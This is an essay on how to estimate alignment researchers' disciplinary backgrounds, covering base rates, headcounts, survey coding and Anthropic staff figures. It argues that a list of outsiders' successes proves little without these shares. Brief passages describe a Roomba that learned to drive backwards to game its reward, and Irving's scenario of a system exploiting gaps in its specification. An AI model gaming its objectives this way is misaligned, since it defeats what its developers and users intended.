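# What share of AI alignment researchers comes from each discipline, and why judging outsiders depends on it

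## Why does a list of outsiders' successes need a base rate?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Many alignment researchers trained in machine learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI. Others came from physics, mathematics, philosophy or neuroscience and produced some of the field's best-known ideas. People who want the field to recruit more widely sometimes list those ideas as evidence that newcomers from other sciences do unusually well at alignment. The list can't support that conclusion without the share of alignment researchers who come from each discipline, which hardly anyone supplies.

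Quanta Magazine gives a small example of the problem these researchers work on. A programmer wanted a Roomba vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, and connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper. The Roomba ended up always driving backwards, which met both objectives as written but did not stop it from bumping into furniture.

Nobody programmed the Roomba to reverse. In ordinary programming, a person writes the steps the computer will follow. *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* instead describes machine learning as "searching over computer programs". The developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and choose a score for its behaviour. A training procedure then changes the numbers little by little in whatever direction improves the score. The resulting program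 scores well, but no person wrote it, and its developers cannot look up what it will do in a situation they never tested. If the score doesn't fully capture what the developers intended, the search can settle on a program that scores well without doing what they wanted.

Leonard Dung's *Values in science and AI alignment research* defines the empirical part of alignment roughly as an area of AI research that investigates how to design AI systems in line with human goals. That definition leaves open what those goals are. In an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, started from a similarly short definition, that AI systems should do what humans want. He then asked which humans, on which topics, and what "want" means. A philosopher or an economist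 is at least as well qualified to answer those questions as an engineer.

### The dispute over other disciplines

The organisers of PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) argue for drawing on many sciences in alignment research. In the summer of 2022 they ran a three-month fellowship in which scholars from fields as far apart as evolutionary biology and economics worked under experienced alignment researchers. They think scholars in these fields already know something about intelligent and complex behaviour, and that alignment researchers can use this knowledge as long as they watch for places where the analogy with AI fails. They also expect people with unusual training to notice problems that the rest of the field neglects. But they consider familiarity with machine learning important for making progress, and after the first summer they concluded that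 fellows who tried to apply their own science to present-day kinds of AI would have benefited from knowing more machine learning.

Irving argues that alignment researchers may have a better than usual chance of finding a new approach that works, because few have been tried. Irving estimates that people have spent only a few thousand person-years on alignment (a person-year is one person working in the field for one year), and most of that went into a handful of approaches. In theoretical computer science, a single idea has sometimes made an apparently impossible problem easy. All of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages, rests on a small number of such ideas. Irving's view also has financial backing. UK AISI sorts the open questions in its research agenda by discipline so that specialists can find their own. Its Alignment Project, which funds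 work on those questions, has £27m to spend together with its partners, and the first round drew more than 800 applications, UK AISI reports.

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever took a different view in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team for aligning AI systems much smarter than humans. They called the task "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and thought great machine-learning experts would be critical to solving it, including those who had never worked on alignment. The announcement was also a recruitment notice, so it may somewhat overstate the need for these experts. They also mentioned that OpenAI was consulting interdisciplinary experts on related social questions.

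Others have given reasons for the same view. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that alignment will probably advance through experiments and often crude hacks, because basically all progress in deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses large neural networks, came that way. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023) tells newcomers that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start deep-learning research, and that most of those who are not yet machine-learning researchers should put experimental skills ahead of the field's conceptual literature. Boaz Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) comes close to contradicting Irving. Barak does not believe that alignment is missing one clever idea, and expects progress to come from many rounds of experiment that turn more computing power into more honest and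 obedient models. Irving also thinks that one new idea probably would not be enough, and hopes for several that fit together.

Experience with existing AI systems has so far supported the machine-learning side. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at the AI company Anthropic, reported that fairly simple additions to training had reduced one kind of misbehaviour by its Claude models to essentially zero. Leike also said plainly that nobody had yet solved the harder problem, which arises once people can no longer understand what a system is doing.

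How far the early success will continue depends on what kind of problem alignment is, and Irving describes two extreme possibilities. In "Adversaria", a capable system finds and exploits any gap between what its developers specified and what they meant, so a method has to withstand the worst case, as a cipher does. In "Basinland", training that starts near good behaviour tends to settle into it, and engineers can get there by combining partial solutions. Irving does not know which is closer to the truth. The experimental habits of machine learning would suit Basinland, but Adversaria would demand a much deeper theory of intelligence, to which a complexity theorist or a physicist might contribute more than another experimenter.

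In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), more than 55% of roughly 125 alignment researchers agreed at least somewhat that alignment should be more multidisciplinary. This figure is a rough guide to opinion at best, because AE Studio recruited nearly all of the respondents by posting on two web forums and itself favours neglected approaches.

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) goes further than the PIBBSS organisers and singles out one discipline. In Wentworth's view, most researchers drift towards easy problems because they see no way to start on the hard ones, whereas physicists who understand the hard ones "tend to immediately see footholds". Wentworth would therefore recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. The evidence is personal experience, in particular with the crowd at ILIAD, a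 theory conference that physicists who saw no foothold would have had little reason to attend. One reviewer of the post also objected that Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of scholars at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers (usually a wider group than alignment researchers). A headcount could settle that disagreement about who is in the field.

Unlike Irving's argument from untried angles, Wentworth's argument depends on how physicists or philosophers have done in alignment so far, and so does any argument from a list of successes.

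### Counting contributions and counting people

A person's *background* is the discipline in which they mainly trained or did research before starting alignment work. An *outsider* is an alignment researcher whose background is not machine learning. The machine-learning experts whom Leike and Sutskever hoped to attract would not count as outsiders, even if they had no alignment experience when they arrived.

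A *tally* is a count of influential alignment contributions by their authors' disciplines. People use similar counts, often informal ones, in arguments about science generally. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* credits outsiders with starting many of the great advances in science, for example by bringing in a method from elsewhere or noticing a puzzle. That may well be true, but it would also be true if ten thousand outsiders had tried and nearly all of them had failed.

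To find out whether a group does unusually well, one has to calculate its *contribution rate*. This is the number of contributions that the tally credits to the group (the *numerator*) divided by the *denominator*, which is either the number of people in the group or the number of person-years they have worked. The *base rate* is the share of all alignment researchers who have a given background. A reader who knows it can turn a tally into a comparison of contribution rates.

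Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a field has 1,000 people and that physicists made 10 of the 40 influential contributions in a tally. If physicists are 10% of the field, then 100 physicists made 10 contributions, or one for every 10 physicists, while the other 900 people made 30, or one for every 30 people. The average physicist made three times as many contributions as the average non-physicist. If physicists are instead 40% of the field, then 400 physicists made those 10 contributions, or one for every 40 physicists, while the other 600 people made 30, or one for every 20 people. In that case, the average physicist made half as many contributions as the average non-physicist.

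The tally is the same in both cases, so someone who knows only that physicists made 10 of the 40 contributions cannot tell whether they are the field's best recruits or its weakest. The comparison would be the same if the field had 300 or 5,000 people instead of 1,000, as long as the shares stayed the same. If physicists are a quarter of the field, they contribute at the same rate per person as everyone else, because they also made a quarter of the contributions.

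The same gap weakens arguments on the other side. Aschenbrenner's point that progress in deep learning came from experiments describes only where the successes came from. If nearly all the effort went into experiments, nearly all the progress would have come from them even if an hour of theory were worth just as much. Likewise, a long list of alignment results by machine-learning researchers would be no surprise in a field made up mostly of machine-learning researchers, and would be little evidence about whether the next person hired should be one.

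### Why the people are harder to count than the papers

The successes in the numerator are easy to list, because influential papers and books carry their authors' names and the authors' careers are usually on public record. For instance, Quanta Magazine traces the prominence of the worry about misaligned AI to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, so a compiler can list that book under philosophy. Two compilers may disagree about which contributions were influential enough to include, and the choice can change the result, but they can compare their lists name by name to see where they differ.

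There is no such list of everyone else who has worked on alignment. People can take up or give up alignment research without telling anyone, unlike doctors, who must be licensed and registered to practise. Publication records only partly fill the gap. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the field moves too quickly for peer-reviewed journals to keep up, and the time it takes to write any paper puts off researchers who think human-level AI is close. A database of authors would miss these researchers, as well as company staff whose work stays internal.

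A tally would also miss people who tried and got nowhere, and they belong in the denominator as much as Bostrom does. Wentworth's post includes an imaginary newcomer, Alice, who spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly concludes that she has no traction on it and moves to governance work. Ten years later, hardly anyone would remember to count her. Even useful work can leave little trace. The PIBBSS organisers judged that at least six of their first 20 fellows had made interesting progress, but that by the end of the summer too little of it had reached a form that other people could read.

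Irving's few thousand person-years is an estimate of the denominator for the whole field, but comparing disciplines requires a breakdown by discipline, which the estimate lacks. An undercount distorts the comparison only if it misses a larger share of some disciplines than of others. For example, a count that misses half the physicists and nobody else makes physicists look twice as productive, relative to their colleagues, as they are.

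Two questions remain. The first is what share of alignment researchers has each background, as far as we can estimate from surveys, staff counts and fellowship programmes. The second is what a contribution rate per person would show if we knew those shares well enough to calculate it. A high rate for physicists might mean that physics is good preparation for alignment, or that only exceptional physicists make the move.

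## Who counts as an alignment researcher, and what counts as a background?

The share of alignment researchers who are physicists depends on who counts as an alignment researcher and who counts as a physicist. Reasonable people define both differently, and the differences can easily double or halve the share.

### How big is the field?

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), one of the few attempts to count everyone in the field, estimates that technical AI safety grew from about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. An FTE is one full-time job's worth of work, so two people working half-time on safety research count as one. McAleese adds about 500 FTEs for non-technical work (policy, governance and advocacy) in 2025, for a total of about 1,100.

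The technical figure comes from a list of 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs in total. The smallest entries are individual researchers, and the largest is UK AISI with 50 FTEs. McAleese looked at staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made an intuitive guess of each organisation's FTEs.

The list covers more than alignment. About 100 of the 604 FTEs are at three organisations that McAleese classes as "evals" (testing what AI systems can do and how they behave). Removing that category would leave out some alignment researchers, because it includes UK AISI, which also does alignment research.

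Several readers told McAleese that the estimate was too low. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, said the center had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed, and added that many academics do safety research without calling it that or belonging to a safety organisation. Others were surprised by the figures for Google DeepMind (30) and Anthropic (40). McAleese conceded that companies like these may have many employees who work on safety part of the time, and that together they could add substantially to the total.

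Another reader noticed that McAleese's newer estimate had higher figures for earlier years than the first estimate did, and inferred that the present figure might also need to rise by 50–100%. That would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. But part of the increase came from a change of method, which weakens this inference. The newer model gives each organisation its current staff for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety FTEs as far back as 2010. McAleese agreed that this makes the early figures too high.

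It also makes growth look slower than it was. At the model's growth rate of 21% a year, the same list would reach about 730 FTEs by late 2026, and the real number is probably higher. *Loss of control*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that the total of 1,100 may be an undercount because it includes only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. 80,000 Hours thinks a few thousand people now work on major AI risks, though not all of them on the risks that alignment research addresses.

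The academics and company staff missing from the list probably come mostly from machine learning. The list does include small organisations with unusual approaches, such as PIBBSS, where outsiders are more common. A survey of the listed organisations would therefore probably overstate outsiders' share of the whole field.

### Where the field ends

Researchers who sort papers rather than people have to write down their definition of safety research, so their disagreements are easy to see. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* covers technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects, and excludes deliberate misuse. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) includes misuse. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, found 2,182 on safety, and describe the definitions they gave the models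 as their main design decision. Someone who studies how to stop criminals misusing chatbots would count as a safety researcher under Silva and Oduro's definition but not under Arb Research's.

Governance work makes the largest difference to McAleese's total. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 60 of the 600 technical FTEs are physicists and that they made 10 of the 40 contributions in a tally. The physicists made one contribution for every 6 people and the other 540 made one for every 18, so the physicists' rate is three times as high. If the headcount also includes 500 governance staff, 10 of them physicists, but the tally stays the same, physicists fall from 10% of the field to about 6%. They now have one contribution for every 7 people, while everyone else has one for every 34. The physicists seem almost five times as productive as the rest instead of three, only because the headcount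 now includes hundreds of people whose work could never have entered the tally.

The same problem arises, on a similar scale, with engineers at AI companies. Arb Research calls repeatedly adjusting a model according to its output, to improve its behaviour, "iterative alignment". At most large AI companies, the teams that refine a model after its main training do this work, and Arb Research estimates their size at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". McAleese's list has only 85 FTEs for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together. Counting the engineers would nearly double the technical field, and most of the people added would presumably have a machine-learning background.

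Whether to count them depends on which contributions the tally includes. One method these teams use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the model for answers like the ones they preferred. 80,000 Hours lists it among the technical approaches to safety and notes that developers use it on most of the leading models. Anyone who tallies that method as an influential alignment contribution should also count the engineers who tried to improve on it and failed, while anyone who considers it ordinary product development should leave out both the method and the engineers. In general, the denominator should contain everyone whose work could have entered the tally if it had been influential enough.

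By that rule, independent researchers belong in the count. McAleese's 2022 estimate included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, more than a quarter of the technical total. Among them were trainees, graduate students and independent researchers such as John Wentworth. The 2025 list names a few individuals but has no general entry for such people. The two totals, which suggest that the field doubled, therefore cover different groups. Without the 80, the number of FTEs at listed organisations roughly tripled, though some of that increase came from organisations that McAleese had missed the first time.

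Students and occasional authors can change a headcount even more. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out the ones about AI safety or AI ethics, and sorted the authors by the keywords in their papers. Of the 9,634 authors who had written only on safety, just 1,233 had more than one paper in the collection. The other 87% presumably include many students who wrote one safety paper and moved on, as well as co-authors who helped with a single experiment.

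Neither number suits every purpose. The larger number gives a student who spent three months on one paper the same weight as someone with a decade in the field, while the smaller leaves out people who tried alignment once and gave up. Counting person-years instead of people would address both problems, but an author list doesn't show how long anyone worked.

A survey can avoid defining the field by letting people decide whether they belong to it. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) accepted anyone who said they worked on research relevant to AI safety or ethics, including students, independent researchers and governance practitioners who may not publish. Of the 93 respondents, only 32 called their main research area technical. That proportion is weak evidence about the field's makeup, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly at one multidisciplinary conference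 and sought out areas with few respondents. But it shows how much self-described safety and ethics researchers can differ from the people who write alignment papers.

### Ways to code a background

The next decision is how to assign each person to a discipline, which survey researchers call coding. A researcher might have studied physics, earned a doctorate in neuroscience and worked as a machine-learning engineer before starting alignment work. This person is a physicist by first degree, a neuroscientist by highest degree and a machine-learning specialist by previous job. If a survey asks only for their discipline, they might give any of the three.

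A person's first degree is the easiest to find and never changes, but it is also the furthest from their research. Classifying people by first degree counts many as physicists who left physics at 21 and have hardly used it since. The highest degree is usually closer to the discipline in which someone mainly trained, but many people in the field have not finished their training. In Bo and colleagues' survey, about 68% of respondents either held a doctorate or were working towards one. The two groups need different treatment, because a physics graduate in the fourth year of a machine-learning doctorate still has physics as their highest degree.

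Classifying researchers by their last job before alignment captures recent skills, but it can let one year in industry outweigh ten in a laboratory. It also hides outsiders who retrain before entering the field. Ngo, for example, advises newcomers to build experimental machine-learning skills first. A physicist who does so by taking an engineering job would no longer count as an outsider when they start alignment work.

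Researchers know their own careers best, so one method is to ask them to name their discipline, but their answers depend on the options offered. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013, that offered eight answers to a question about each respondent's main academic discipline. Of the 170 people who answered, 107 chose computer science, 20 philosophy, 14 psychology or cognitive science, and 10 "Mathematics/Physics". Because mathematics and physics shared an option, we can't tell how many respondents were physicists, and there was no option for machine learning.

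A definition of a machine-learning background can also be so broad that it leaves few outsiders to study. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, all of whom had either completed graduate coursework in machine learning or worked with it professionally for at least a year. That is a sensible test of whether someone knows enough to answer questions about the subject. But if it were used to code backgrounds, a physicist with ten years of research and one graduate machine-learning course would be classified under machine learning.

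Some surveys record what researchers work on now, which is easy to confuse with their background. Bo and colleagues grouped their respondents by research area: technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative. A philosopher who now runs experiments on language models counts as technical in that scheme, and a physicist who writes about regulation counts as governance. The share of respondents in each area therefore can't be converted into the share who studied each discipline.

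The remaining option is to record several backgrounds for each person. This keeps the most information and lets later readers apply their own rules. But the shares then add up to more than 100%, and a pie chart or a simple comparison of physicists with machine-learning people would count some people twice. To avoid this, an analyst can split a person between disciplines, say half to physics and half to machine learning, as long as they split that person's contributions the same way. They can also compare everyone with any physics background to everyone with none.

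### Why machine learning is hard to code

To separate outsiders from everyone else, an analyst has to decide which backgrounds count as machine learning. Degree titles rarely show this, because most people who write a doctoral thesis on machine learning receive their degree from a computer science department, as do people who write about databases, graphics or the theory of computation.

The Computing Research Association (CRA) surveys North American computing departments every year. Its *Taulbee Survey Shows Record Number of Graduates and Strong Enrollment* (2024) reports that artificial intelligence and machine learning together were by far the most popular specialty among new doctorates, but accounted for only somewhat more than a quarter of those whose specialty CRA knew. A new computer science doctorate is therefore more likely to be in something else. The proportion in machine learning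 is surely much higher among alignment researchers, but a count of their computer science degrees would not show it.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 40 of 100 alignment researchers have computer science doctorates, 25 of them for work on machine learning, and that the other 60 come from fields such as physics and philosophy. Outsiders to machine learning are then 75% of the group. Counting every computer science doctorate as machine learning lowers that share to 60% and means that the complexity theorists whom Irving especially hopes to attract no longer count as outsiders. Counting only degrees with "machine learning" in the title raises the share to nearly 100%.

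Departments are no better a guide than titles. Roytburg works in Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department and Miller in Emory's computer science department, so an analyst who went by department would place these two co-authors in different disciplines. CRA's doctoral figures also leave out anyone who worked on neural networks in a physics, statistics or neuroscience department, because CRA collects them from programmes in computer science, computer engineering and information.

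The best way to establish someone's background is to read what they wrote before they came to alignment, starting with their thesis. A compiler can do this for the few dozen authors in a tally, but hardly for the 600 people in a headcount, many of whom have no public thesis. In practice, a tally often uses biographies, while a headcount uses a survey question or a list of degrees. Relying on these different sources can lead to badly wrong conclusions, even if both counts are accurate.

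### When the tally and the headcount use different rules

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 30 have a first degree in physics, but only 10 have physics as their highest degree, because the other 20 went on to doctorates in other subjects. Of the 40 influential contributions tallied, 10 came from people with a first degree in physics.

If the analyst uses first degrees throughout, 30 physicists made 10 contributions, or 0.33 each, and the other 70 people made 30, or 0.43 each, so the physicists did slightly worse. Now suppose the tally of contributions uses first degrees, perhaps because biographies often mention that someone "trained as a physicist", but the headcount comes from a survey that asked for the highest degree. The headcount now includes only 10 physicists, so the same 10 contributions come to 1.0 each, while the other 30 are divided among 90 people, or 0.33 each. The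 physicists appear three times as productive as everyone else because the tally and the headcount define "physicist" differently.

Using highest degrees throughout is as legitimate as using first degrees, but it also requires knowing how many of the 10 contributions came from the 10 people who stayed in physics. The last two rows of the table assume they made 4, which gives both groups an average of 0.4 contributions per person.

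| Rule for the tally | Rule for the headcount | Contributions per physicist | Contributions per other researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree | First degree | 10 ÷ 30 = 0.33 | 30 ÷ 70 = 0.43 |
| First degree | Highest degree | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.0 | 30 ÷ 90 = 0.33 |
| Highest degree | Highest degree | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 | 36 ÷ 90 = 0.4 |
| Highest degree | First degree | 4 ÷ 30 = 0.13 | 36 ÷ 70 = 0.51 |

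The two consistent rows differ because the first covers everyone who once studied physics, while the third covers people whose main training was in physics. The second and fourth rows are mismatched, so they don't measure anything meaningful. The mismatched figure of 1.0 would be right only if the 10 people who stayed in physics made all 10 contributions and the 20 who left made none.

The error probably favours outsiders more often than it hurts them. An unusual early career makes a good story, so people who write about a successful researcher tend to mention it, whereas a survey that allows one background per person tends to record the most recent training. Anyone who combines a tally with someone else's headcount should first check that both used the same rule. If they did not, the tally should be recoded, because it is much shorter.

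### People in the field and people who might have joined it

So far the denominator has been the physicists who work on alignment. Dividing instead by all the physicists who might have entered the field, whether or not they did, can give a very different result.

To continue the example, suppose that the 30 people with physics degrees came from a pool of 60,000 physicists, and the other 70 researchers came from a pool of 14,000 machine-learning specialists. Then one in 2,000 physicists entered alignment, compared with one in 200 machine-learning specialists. The machine-learning group made about 1.3 times as many contributions per alignment researcher as the physicists, but about 13 times as many per person in the original pool, because machine-learning specialists were also ten times as likely to enter alignment.

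Dividing physicists' alignment work by the number of physicists in the field shows how productive they were compared with their colleagues. This is what people mean when they claim that outsiders do unusually well. Dividing by the number of physicists in the whole profession shows how much alignment work the profession has produced for its size, which depends heavily on how many physicists have heard of alignment and can find a job in it. A low figure might mean that physicists are unsuited to the work, or only that nobody has asked them to do it. Someone planning a recruitment drive would want to know which, but couldn't learn that from the figure alone.

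The pool is also much harder to define. It could include everyone with a physics degree, only working researchers, or only those who know what alignment is, and these groups differ enormously in size. Applicants make a more useful pool because they know about the field and want to enter it, and funders and training programmes already have their names. For example, if UK AISI's Alignment Project recorded every applicant's background by the same rule and followed up both funded and rejected applicants, it could compare disciplines among people who had all tried to enter the field.

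## What do surveys and staff counts say about researchers' disciplines?

Several surveys of alignment researchers cover their opinions and jobs, but few report what the respondents studied. The ones that record degrees cover only a single company or a handful of interviewees. Their figures suggest that physicists and mathematicians are common in some parts of the field, but can't be used to work out any discipline's share of the whole.

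### A survey of alignment researchers

AE Studio, a for-profit company, aimed its 2024 survey at technical alignment researchers. It posted a link on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two web forums popular with people in the field, and offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each respondent who was an alignment researcher with a current grant. About 125 people answered. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports $3,720 in donations, which covers 93 respondents. The other 30 or so presumably had no grant or answered after March 9, when the company stopped donating.

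The invitation was broader than that definition. In the comments under *Survey for alignment researchers!*, a reader asked whether someone who had only taken an introductory course counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that it would encourage anyone "associated with alignment" to take part. One respondent later said they weren't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. They had heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a research programme that takes newcomers, and had answered largely to send the $40 donation to the camp. The camp received 37 of the 93 donations, more than any other organisation, though only seven respondents reported being involved with it.

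Another forum reader gave up on the form because it was too long, and predicted that the people who finished it would be junior and loosely involved. AE Studio answered that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Some respondents named their employers, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit safety laboratory, but nobody named Google DeepMind or UK AISI.

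That is a fair answer to the worry about juniors, but it doesn't address people who never saw the posts. A machine-learning professor who does alignment research but reads neither forum had little chance of taking part, so the sample probably contains too many outsiders.

AE Studio published no breakdown of what respondents had studied, so even a better sample would not have settled the question of disciplines. The write-up describes demographic questions about respondents' involvement in the field and their current role. Respondents also said whether they thought alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics, engineering or something similar, and women were slightly less likely than men to think so. These answers are not much use even as a measure of opinion about outsiders, because the question groups physicists and mathematicians with computer scientists.

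In the written answers, several respondents wanted more cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists, and others mentioned neuroscience, law and philosophy. One complained that alignment is "dominated by computer scientists who don't know much about human nature". AE Studio thought this summed up many of the other answers, but did not vouch for its accuracy. A respondent could get that impression whether computer scientists made up 50% of the field or 90%.

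The company also released the anonymised answers and the code for its *alignment survey dashboard*, so others can group the respondents as they like. One respondent did so and found that about 55% of those who had published a paper supported pausing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not. If the two groups differ that much in their opinions, they may also differ in their training. A tally of influential contributions draws mainly on people who publish, so anyone who uses data like these to estimate researchers' disciplines should check whether the shares change when unpublished respondents are excluded.

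Chance would also affect the survey's result. If exactly 10% of alignment researchers were physicists, a random sample of 93 would usually contain between 4% and 16% physicists. In the imaginary tally from the first section, physicists made 10 of 40 contributions. They would have contributed at eight times the rate of everyone else if they were 4% of the field, but at less than twice the rate if they were 16%.

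### Surveys of wider groups

Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reached far fewer people in the field. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about one in ten answered. Of these, 9.3% said they worked on AI safety. That would be ten people if all 111 respondents answered the question, but the published percentages for all the job types fit exactly if only 86 did, which would make it eight. Most of them came from one fellowship in Cambridge. The question was also about people's current work, not their background.

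Someone could extend Roytburg and Miller's author study to cover disciplines by looking up the doctorates of the 1,233 safety authors with more than one paper. This would be tedious, but it would produce a much larger count than any survey so far. It would still miss researchers who don't publish at conferences, so it would probably overcount people from machine learning.

### How eleven researchers entered the field

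Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety work, interviewed eleven safety researchers about their careers. All had studied at least one scientific or technical subject at university, most often computer science or mathematics. Three had dropped out of a doctorate. Almost all the others had finished or were working on one, often in machine learning and otherwise in a related subject such as computer science or cognitive science.

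The interviewer warned that the interviewees were not a random sample and that readers should allow for survivorship bias, the distortion from looking only at people who stayed in the field. If, for example, philosophers leave alignment more often than computer scientists because fewer jobs are open to them, interviews with those who remain would undercount philosophers and overstate their contribution rate.

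All of the interviewees knew of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or of the related rationalist community, and most were active in one or the other. AE Studio found its survey respondents on LessWrong and the EA Forum, which belong to the same two communities. The interviews and the survey are therefore likely to miss the same people, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated samples.

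The interviews do give details of individual careers, which show how hard it can be to assign someone a background. Ondrej Bajgar took a first degree in mathematics, then worked on machine learning at IBM before turning to safety, and could be counted under either field. Vael Gates, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, would be the clearest outsider of the group, but told Nonlinear not to consider them an AI safety researcher. Removing one person from a sample of eleven changes the shares by several percentage points.

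Some of the others became interested in AI risk before they had settled on a discipline. Stephen Casper was heading for biology and bioinformatics, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and switched to statistics and machine learning. Justin Shovelain had been reading about the risks since about 2003 and picked university courses in computer science, mathematics and physics because they seemed useful for reducing those risks.

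People like Casper have a machine-learning background partly because they decided to work on alignment. A survey ten years after that decision would count them as insiders. If many researchers took this route, machine learning's large share of the field partly reflects what recruits learned after deciding to join, so it is weaker evidence than it seems of where the field finds them.

### Degrees at Anthropic

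In Anthropic's early days, when it had 24 technical staff, one of its engineers counted their degrees. Twelve people had doctorates, nine of them in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None of the 24 had a doctorate in machine learning, although Anthropic had hired two people who did by the time the engineer published the count. Among the twelve without doctorates, computer science was the most common degree. The rest had studied physics, mathematics, engineering or biology, except for one person with a high-school equivalency certificate.

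Physicists with doctorates were thus 38% of the technical staff. If they made up the same share of the whole field, the physicists in the imaginary tally would have contributed at little more than half the rate of everyone else. But the engineer considered Anthropic unusual and did not expect its staff to resemble the wider field. The engineer did think the count reflected a broader shift towards experimental work.

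The company trains large neural networks but began with no machine-learning doctorates, possibly because people who know the underlying mathematics can learn machine learning quickly. The same engineer estimated that someone who already knows multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability needs only a few months of full-time study before a lack of machine-learning knowledge is no longer the main obstacle to getting a job as a machine-learning engineer. Physicists normally learn all three subjects as undergraduates.

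Some of the nine had probably done much more than their few months before they arrived. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, and a physicist who had spent years training language models at OpenAI would count under physics by highest degree but under machine learning by last job. Classified by last job, the early staff might have included few outsiders.

A later statement is vaguer. Anthropic tells applicants on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half its technical staff had no prior machine-learning experience and that about half have doctorates. If these are the same people, many of its technical staff still have doctorates from other sciences. If the two halves don't overlap, everyone who was new to machine learning lacked a doctorate, and many of them might be software engineers with computer science degrees. Anthropic may also have set a fairly high bar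 for what counts as experience, since it wants to encourage applicants who have never worked in machine learning.

*Anthropic's Talent Profile*, by the AI developer community SuanNi, gives a much lower figure for doctorates. It summarises an analysis of 1,680 Anthropic engineers' résumés by the head of talent at the recruitment firm Fonzi AI, identified only as Seb. Seb reported that 13.7% of the engineers had doctorates in June 2026.

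That is hard to reconcile with "about half". If 13.7% of the 1,680 engineers have doctorates, that is about 230 people. For half of all technical staff to have doctorates, Anthropic would need at least 1,220 researchers besides the engineers, even if every researcher had one.

More likely, the two figures describe the company at different times. By Seb's count, Anthropic hired 686 engineers in 2025 and another 455 by June 2026, together about two-thirds of the 1,680. Half of the engineers had more than twelve years of work experience, and half had worked at one of the largest technology companies. Anthropic may have written its statement before most of the engineers joined.

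Seb's analysis deserves little weight. As a recruiter, Seb has a commercial interest in telling engineers what employers want, and SuanNi doesn't explain how Seb obtained the résumés or decided who was an engineer. The summary also gives the level of people's degrees but not the subjects, so readers can't use it to distinguish physicists from computer scientists even if its numbers are right.

### Why a company's staff are not a sample of the field

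Most of Anthropic's technical staff build, train and run Claude rather than work on alignment. In the résumés that SuanNi describes, 40% of engineers listed work on infrastructure, such as databases and distributed systems. Only 3.3%, or about 55 people, listed experience with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Among the 172 engineers with less than six years' experience, 6%, or about ten people, had been through an alignment research scholarship.

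Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that the people working on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Even if Anthropic had 200 of them, five times McAleese's estimate, they would be only 12% of its 1,680 staff. Any figure for the whole company would therefore mostly reflect the disciplines of the other 88%.

Anthropic's hiring also favours certain people. It tests technical applicants with live coding exercises, and advises anyone with an engineering background to apply as an engineer because they will do better in the interviews. A mathematician who works on alignment with pen and paper might fail the test or never apply. Most of the staff live in the San Francisco Bay Area. The founders' acquaintances could also have had a large effect on the mix of disciplines early on, when three former colleagues from a physics department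 would have been an eighth of the technical staff.

Leaving engineers out of the count to avoid this problem would exclude many people at Anthropic who should be included. Anthropic tells applicants that its engineers do lots of research, its researchers do lots of engineering, and all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author. Engineers can therefore appear in a tally of influential contributions, so those who work on alignment belong in the headcount too. A useful count would start with everyone on the company's alignment teams, whatever their titles, and look up what each person studied.

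### Philosophers at AI companies

Journalists have often written about AI companies hiring philosophers, but they tend to name individuals rather than report what share of researchers are philosophers. *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations*, a list on the academic philosophy news site Daily Nous, names four at Anthropic, including Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith. It names five at Google DeepMind and adds that there are probably others.

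In June 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark recommended philosophy to young people. He said of philosophers that the company had "just hired a whole bunch of them", but did not say how many. The University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) repeated his comment to prospective students.

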